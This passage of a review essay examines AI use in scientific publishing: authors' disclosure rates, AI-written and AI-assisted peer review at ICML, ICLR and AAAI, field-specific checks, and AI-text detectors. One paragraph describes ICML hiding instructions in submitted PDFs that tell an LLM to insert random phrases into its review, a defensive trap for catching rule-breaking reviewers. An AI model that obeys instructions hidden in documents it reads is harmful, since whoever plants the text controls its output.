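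Unclear rules are the best-documented reason for not disclosing AI use. Kelly and colleagues checked 32 orthopaedic and general medical journals for AI policies in March and April 2026. Of the 29 journals with a policy, 28 required disclosure, but they differed on whether the statement belonged in the methods, a separate section or the cover letter. Only 41% of the policies covered data analysis. Sage, a large publisher, requires disclosure for generative tools such as ChatGPT but not for "assistive" ones such as Grammarly, according to *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process*, so whether an author must disclose a correction can depend on which tool made it.

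Matsubara (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many journals exempt grammar and spelling checks but require disclosure when AI helps to "revise" or "edit" a paper. If an author asks a chatbot to fix the grammar in a paragraph and it also rearranges half the sentences, it isn't obvious which rule applies.

Unclear rules can't fully explain why so few authors disclose AI use. BMJ Group asked every submitting author directly, so nobody had to work out whether or where to add a statement, yet the disclosure rate was only 5.7%.

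When authors don't disclose AI use, the main reason is fear of being judged, according to Avi Staiman, who has trained more than 30,000 researchers in using AI. Staiman's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use and What Publishers Should Not Do* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026) says that authors worry about the one editor or reviewer who dislikes AI and recommends rejection. Staiman's company, which helps authors prepare papers, is also getting more requests to remove signs of AI from text. This testimony is useful, but people who attend training or pay for editing may be more anxious than most, and Staiman doesn't report how many gave this reason.

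The fear may be partly justified. In the JAMA Network study, authors had disclosed AI use more often in manuscripts that were rejected or withdrawn before review than in those that were accepted or sent back for revision. But Evanko and Di Natale found that AACR was also more likely to reject manuscripts before review if they contained detected AI text, whether or not the authors came from English-speaking countries. Manuscripts with AI text may therefore be weaker on average. To find out whether disclosure itself hurts a manuscript's chances, someone would have to show editors the same manuscript with and without the statement.

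Mohapatra and Pruthi describe an experiment in which readers rated abstracts written by people and edited by an LLM highest for clarity, and abstracts written entirely by an LLM lowest for quality and trust. Readers speculated about the text's origin when there was no disclosure, and trusted it more when there was. Authors who use an LLM only for editing may therefore have less to fear from readers than they think.

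Many authors also think that editing doesn't need a mention. More than 90% of 5,229 academics in a *Nature* survey considered AI editing and translation acceptable under at least some conditions, according to *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026). People can accept a use and still think it should be disclosed, but the low rating for editing among computer scientists suggests that many see no need to disclose it. In a survey of 777 researchers that Mohapatra and Pruthi cite, possible reasons for not disclosing included having decided for oneself that the use was appropriate and seeing AI as normal. However, people still disclose editing when a venue makes it easy and expected, as the ICLR statements show.

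### Should authors disclose language help?

Alex Glynn, of the University of Louisville, thinks authors should disclose AI use. The researchers He and Bu describe authors' reluctance to do so as a "cautious approach", but Bradford reports in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that Glynn compares it to hiding a conflict of interest and calls it "a lie". Glynn wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing", because nobody can say where that ends. Language help can also change a paper's scientific claims. If a translation turns "may reduce" into "reduces", the claim becomes stronger than the authors intended, and a reader who knows about the translation has a reason to check.

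Disclosure can benefit authors too. Perlis argues that it makes them stop, at least briefly, to consider that they are responsible for every word. It can also help an author if a detector later flags their paper for more extensive AI use than they disclosed.

One objection to disclosure statements is that they tell readers very little. If about nine in ten biomedical papers have some LLM help, as estimates for December 2025 suggest, a note that ChatGPT improved the English hardly distinguishes one paper from another. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, objects to yes-or-no statements because they group minor language help with AI use that affected how authors interpreted their data. Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that disclosing translation can reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker, which may bias reviewers. They suggest hiding statements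 about language help until the review is over.

Mohapatra and Pruthi would make disclosure mandatory for tasks such as generating synthetic data, recommended for code and translation, and optional for editing. This focuses most of the effort on information readers can use, although code arguably belongs in the mandatory group because a mistake in an analysis script can change a paper's result. Making disclosure optional for editing brings back the boundary problem that Glynn describes. A checkbox on the submission form for any language help, hidden from reviewers, would avoid most of this problem because authors wouldn't have to decide whether their editing was light enough to leave out.

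## Which quality checks work in each field?

Computing, biomedical and environmental fields all rely on peer review, the only check that conferences have tested in large randomised experiments since LLMs arrived. In those experiments, letting reviewers use an LLM hardly changed which papers were accepted, but AI feedback led some reviewers to write more informative reviews. Each group of fields also has its own checks, such as rerunning code in computing, registering trials in medicine and testing a pattern on new field data in ecology. There is much less evidence on how well these field-specific checks catch errors that AI introduces.

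### AI-written reviews

Reviewers for computing conferences started using LLMs before journal reviewers did. Liang and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024, but found no significant use in reviews for Nature portfolio journals.

Shen and Wang (2026) found in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* that journals have since begun to catch up with conferences in the use of AI-generated reviews. They trained a detector on real reviews from 2021 and imitations by the LLM DeepSeek, then ran it on about 9,000 later reviews. At the ICLR conference, the share classified as AI-generated rose from 0% for 2023 to 7% for 2024 and 20% for 2025. At *Nature Communications*, which publishes research from across the natural sciences, it rose from under 1% to 2% and then 12%. If the ICLR years are conference years, reviewers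 wrote the 2025 batch in late 2024, so the gap between reviews written at the same time would be larger than eight points.

Both figures probably miss a lot of lighter AI use. Shen and Wang report that more than half of 1,600 academics in a *Nature* survey had used AI while reviewing. Detectors may also do badly on medical reviews. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites a biomedical test in which detectors mistook 82.8% of AI-written reviews for human ones.

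Rules on using AI in peer review vary. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submissions with LLMs it hasn't approved, and many journals restrict or ban AI in reviewing. PREreview, a site where anyone can review preprints, expects people to write their own reviews and declare any AI help. It is now revising its policy, partly because some reviewers declare their AI use properly but publish several reviews very quickly (Sansing, 2026, *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*).

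### What a ban on LLMs changed

ICML, a machine-learning conference, tested two policies on LLM use in peer review in 2026. The conservative policy banned any use of LLMs in reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers took papers whose authors had agreed to the permissive policy, randomly moved 1,686 to the conservative one, and compared these with the 15,191 that stayed.

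The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers reviewed under the ban and 26.5% of those reviewed under the permissive policy, and average scores differed by 0.01 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. The senior researchers who oversee reviewers rated these reviews slightly higher, but adjusting for length halved the difference.

This is better evidence about the ban than about LLMs, because many reviewers broke the rules. The organisers also randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy. Pangram's detector classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. If the ban changed how only 13 reviewers in 100 worked, and using an LLM raised a reviewer's score by 0.3 points, the average would move by 0.04, within the experiment's margin of error of 0.07. In an anonymous survey, however, 22.5% of reviewers under the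 ban said they had used an LLM, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. If those answers are accurate, the experiment would have detected a 0.3-point effect.

ICML also hid instructions in each PDF telling an LLM to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this check caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. Of these people, 398 were reviewing on behalf of their own submissions, and ICML rejected the 497 papers involved. The chance of wrongly flagging even one review was about 1 in 10,000. But if about half of the 53,000 reviews under the ban involved AI, as Pangram's results suggest, the check caught only 3% of the AI-involved reviews. It works on people who upload the PDF to an LLM and paste the answer into their review, and anyone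 who knows about it can avoid it.

### AI feedback and AI reviews

ICLR ran an experiment in 2025 with more encouraging results. An LLM suggested improvements to more than 20,000 newly submitted reviews, according to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). The reviewers who received suggestions were chosen at random and could ignore them. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, about 27% of these reviewers revised their reviews, and the revised reviews were longer and more informative in a blinded evaluation. NeurIPS has since designed an experiment that compares unassisted reviewing with two kinds of LLM help.

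AAAI, another AI conference, added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers in its 2026 main track. The system checked each paper in stages and could run code to test calculations. It finished in under a day and cost less than $1 per paper (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Authors and reviewers who answered a survey rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and were more likely to overemphasise minor points. Only 14% of the reviewers and committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

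Studies in medicine disagree on whether AI or human peer reviews are better. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) cites a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two editors at a cardiology journal compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who had written each review, and rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. King and Worthington's own test used 124 papers submitted to a Harvard service that pays expert reviewers well. Claude's reviews scored higher than the human reviews on every measure and made incorrect claims about a third as often. Another AI model judged most of the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample. The test didn't measure whether the papers improved after revision, which matters more than how good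 a review looks.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before the ICML deadline. Among the 869 authors who answered a survey, 35% of those with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said it had prompted new experiments (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*). Satisfied authors were probably more likely to respond, and Google helped write the report. Still, running a new experiment is a real change to a paper, and because the feedback goes privately to authors, human reviewers still make the decision. ICLR offered the tool to authors in September 2026 (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026, *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*).

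### More papers than reviewers can handle

Computing conferences have a strong reason to try AI reviewing, because their submissions are growing quickly. Kim and colleagues report that submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. At CHI, a conference on how people use computers, they rose from 3,182 to 6,730. AAAI went from about 15,000 to over 30,000 in a single year and needed a committee of more than 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous size. ICLR may have grown even faster, from 11,603 submissions for 2025 to 60,000 for 2027, but the 2027 figure comes from a Mastodon post (Hiemstra, 2026), which is weak evidence.

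Not all of this growth is due to LLMs, since AI research was expanding anyway. ICML's main track needed 90,822 reviews in 2026, or about five per reviewer. ICML now requires each paper to nominate a qualified reviewer, and anyone who submits four or more papers must help run the process. These rules keep the number of reviewers growing with the number of papers, but they don't make reviewers more experienced. Over a third of respondents to ICML's survey hadn't finished a PhD.

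Reviewer overload also undermines the rules on AI. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline LLM use often blamed their workload. A sharp rise in submissions can therefore lead to more AI-written reviews, which are less likely to contain an independent judgment.

Ferrari and colleagues expect an influx of AI-assisted syntheses in ecology, but there seem to be no comparable submission figures for environmental journals.

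### The same script in three fields

Suppose a coding agent writes a script to test whether two groups of five lakes differ, using ten samples from each lake. The script runs without errors but treats the 100 samples as independent, although samples from the same lake resemble each other. If half of the variation is between lakes, the script will report a significant difference about 40% of the time when there is none, instead of the intended 5%.

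The same script could wrongly treat ten blood samples from each of ten patients, or ten scores for each of ten trained AI models, as 100 independent observations. The mistake is the same in all three fields, but the chance that someone will find it differs.

### Computing: rerun it

If computer scientists share their code and data, anyone can rerun the script, but doing so repeats any mistakes in it. To find those mistakes, someone has to read the code or train more models and see whether the reported difference holds up. Repeating an experiment in this way is much easier in computing than in other fields, though it can be very expensive for a large model.

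Rerunning code is better at catching results that no code produced, such as the placeholder numbers that Shah found in some ICLR 2027 submissions. A text search would miss these numbers if the authors had deleted the note admitting to them, but rerunning the code would still catch them.

Automated reference checks catch fabricated references and little else. The lookup takes little effort, but someone has to sort through the false alarms by hand, as Sakai and colleagues did. Conferences can also impose penalties. For example, ICLR rejects papers with undisclosed extensive LLM use, noting that such use often produces hallucinated references. It isn't clear yet whether penalties reduce fabrications.

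An editor can also ask the authors about their paper. At TMLR, a machine-learning journal, an editor asked authors to state their research problem, explain a symbol and show where the paper supported a claim in the abstract. Some couldn't answer, according to the Chinese news article *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026). These questions take minutes and are fair to authors who used an LLM carefully. They could expose our script's mistake if the editor happened to ask what counts as one observation.

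To limit the number of submissions, arXiv's computer science section has, since October 2025, accepted review articles and position papers, which argue for a point of view, only after a journal or conference has accepted them. The rule targets papers that LLMs can produce easily without any new experiment. It also delays honest authors, and it has no effect on research papers with faulty scripts.

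### Biomedicine: state the plan first

Researchers normally register a clinical trial's main outcome before enrolling the first patient. This makes it harder to test many outcomes and report whichever one worked, which is more tempting when an AI agent can run 50 analyses in an afternoon. Registration takes little time compared with running a trial, and some evidence suggests it works. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of 30 large US-funded heart trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to register them. Other things also changed over those years, and the comparison predates LLMs.

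A detailed analysis plan would also help reviewers check the analysis script. If the plan names the patient as the unit of analysis, a statistical reviewer can see that a test treating 100 samples as separate units doesn't match it. But outsiders often can't rerun the analysis because patient data are confidential, and much laboratory research has no public plan.

Registration does little to prevent formulaic papers based on public health surveys, because authors can look at the data before writing the plan. Publishers including PLOS and Frontiers have therefore tightened their screening of such submissions. An editor can search for earlier papers on the same exposure and disease, and ask why the authors left out some years of data. This takes perhaps half an hour and should catch repeated papers and some selective reporting, but not a missing variable.

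Medical researchers also have reporting guidelines for studies that use or test LLMs, such as TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist published in 2025. The guidelines list details to report, such as the model version and the prompts, which others need to repeat the study. A complete checklist doesn't show that the model's answers were right, and the guidelines don't cover ordinary trial reports written with an LLM's help.

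### Environmental fields: find out where the data came from

Two sets of advice for environmental researchers came out in August 2026. The seven guidelines from Ferrari and colleagues ask ecologists to:

- start from field observation and theory
- use generative AI only where it suits the task
- follow the usual rules of statistical inference
- consider who benefits from easier access to data
- write accurately and inclusively
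- put critical thinking before efficiency
- think about AI's role in teaching, reviewing and other work

King and colleagues offer more practical advice in ten rules for AI-written code. They tell researchers to know their subject, choose a suitable tool, set it up properly, limit its access to files, protect private data, keep conversations short, verify the output, document decisions, use AI to follow good coding practice, and prepare for a future with less coding.

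Much of this advice is sensible and uncontroversial. Ferrari and colleagues' guideline on data with an unknown sampling design would change ecology the most. They recommend using such data only to explore, then testing any pattern on newly collected data. This would catch many chance findings, but it can take a field season. They also recommend working with the people who collected the data, which may take only an email. In our example, those people would know which samples came from the same lake, even if that column were missing from the online table.

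For code, the most useful rule is to check results at several stages instead of only at the end. The wildfire team mapped intermediate results, tested how the code handled missing values, and had one AI model criticise code that another had written. Using a second model takes little effort, but two models trained on similar text may overlook the same mistake.

Running the script on data with a known answer is a stronger test. King and colleagues don't list it, although it fits their rule on verification. The ecologist could simulate 1,000 datasets, each with ten lakes and no difference between the groups, run the script on each and count the results that are significant at the 5% level. A correct script would give about 50, and this one would give about 400. The test takes about an hour and works equally well for patients or trained models. The ecologist should decide how the simulated lakes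 vary, because an agent that ignored the lakes in the analysis may also ignore them in the simulation.

Testing the code can't check the observations. If someone recorded the wrong species of frog or used a badly calibrated oxygen meter, a correct script will produce the same wrong result every time. Returning to the lake can't confirm the original observation, because the water and the animals have changed since. Researchers have to check observations as they make them, for example by taking a photograph, keeping a specimen, having a second observer or calibrating the instrument. They also need to keep the original records where an agent can't overwrite them, which is a good reason to follow the rule on limiting access.

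Both sets of advice come mainly from their authors' experience and reading. Nobody seems to have tested whether scientists who follow them make fewer mistakes.

| Check | What it catches | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning LLMs in reviewing | Careless rule-breaking | Rejected papers and lost reviews | Randomised trial: decisions hardly changed |
| AI feedback to reviewers | Vague reviews | Little per review | Randomised trial: 27% revised their reviews |
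| AI review of every paper | Technical errors | Under $1 per paper | Survey ratings and a test with inserted errors |
| Reference lookup | Fabricated references | Sorting out false alarms | Finds them, but no sign yet that authors invent fewer |
| Rerunning shared code | Invented results, broken code | Computing time | None found for AI errors |
| Questions to authors | Authors who don't know their own paper | Minutes per paper | Individual cases |
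| arXiv's limit on reviews | Mass-produced review papers | Delay for honest authors | None found |
| Trial registration | Switched outcomes | Little compared with the trial | Before-and-after comparison, older than LLMs |
| Reporting guidelines | Missing model versions and prompts | Authors' time | None found |
| Screening dataset papers | Repeated papers, selected years | Editors' time | None found |
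| Data with a known answer | Code that runs but is wrong | About an hour | None found for AI-written research code |
| New field data | Chance patterns | Up to a field season | None found |

### Detect the text or check the claims?

The organisers of the 2026 position paper track at NeurIPS made the most detailed case for detecting AI text. They required people to write most of each paper themselves and use AI only for copy-editing. They argue that an author who submits AI-generated text leaves unpaid reviewers to verify it, because reviewers can't tell whether the author checked every line.

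NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 of the track's 969 submissions (18.4%) and asked for proof that the authors had written another 123 themselves. Pangram's detector scored passages of about 100 words. NeurIPS rejected a paper if at least 90% of its passages looked AI-generated, or if it scored lower but had other warning signs, such as authors who hadn't declared any AI use. Authors who were allowed to appeal had to supply a version history showing that the ideas came before the AI edits.

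Before using the detector, the NeurIPS organisers tested it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference that predated ChatGPT. It flagged none, so it rarely mistakes purely human papers for AI. Telling a polished paper from a generated one is harder, and the organisers had samples from only ten papers to test this. The detector flagged none of the permitted uses, but ten correct results out of ten are compatible with a true error rate as high as 26%. In a much larger test, described by Kim and colleagues in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), five detectors often labelled human-written reviews as AI after an LLM had polished them. The error rate at NeurIPS was probably lower, because the organisers were checking papers rather than reviews and required most of a paper to look AI-generated. Authors who had an LLM translate their whole paper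 could still be wrongly flagged.

Checking claims makes sense because knowing whether a person or an LLM wrote a sentence tells you little about whether it is true. An author can describe a forged blot in their own words, and a careful scientist can have an LLM translate a sound result. Our faulty script would pass any text detector if a person wrote the paper around it. Even *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, a pledge not to review papers that appear to be mostly AI-generated, states that longer-term solutions shouldn't rely heavily on detection.

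Running a detector takes seconds, but checking a claim can take a day or a whole field season, and may require a laboratory. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that science has to correct the imbalance between the effort of generating papers and the effort of verifying them. AI reviewers that run calculations for under a dollar could help in computing, but they can't inspect a tissue sample or a lake.

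AI-text detection is easiest to justify for position papers, which have no experiment to rerun and depend on the author's own reasoning. It is a poor basis for rejecting a clinical trial or a bird survey, because the raw data are much better evidence and many authors have good reasons to use an LLM for their English. Journals in those fields would do better to spend money on statistical reviewers and on storing original records than on detection.
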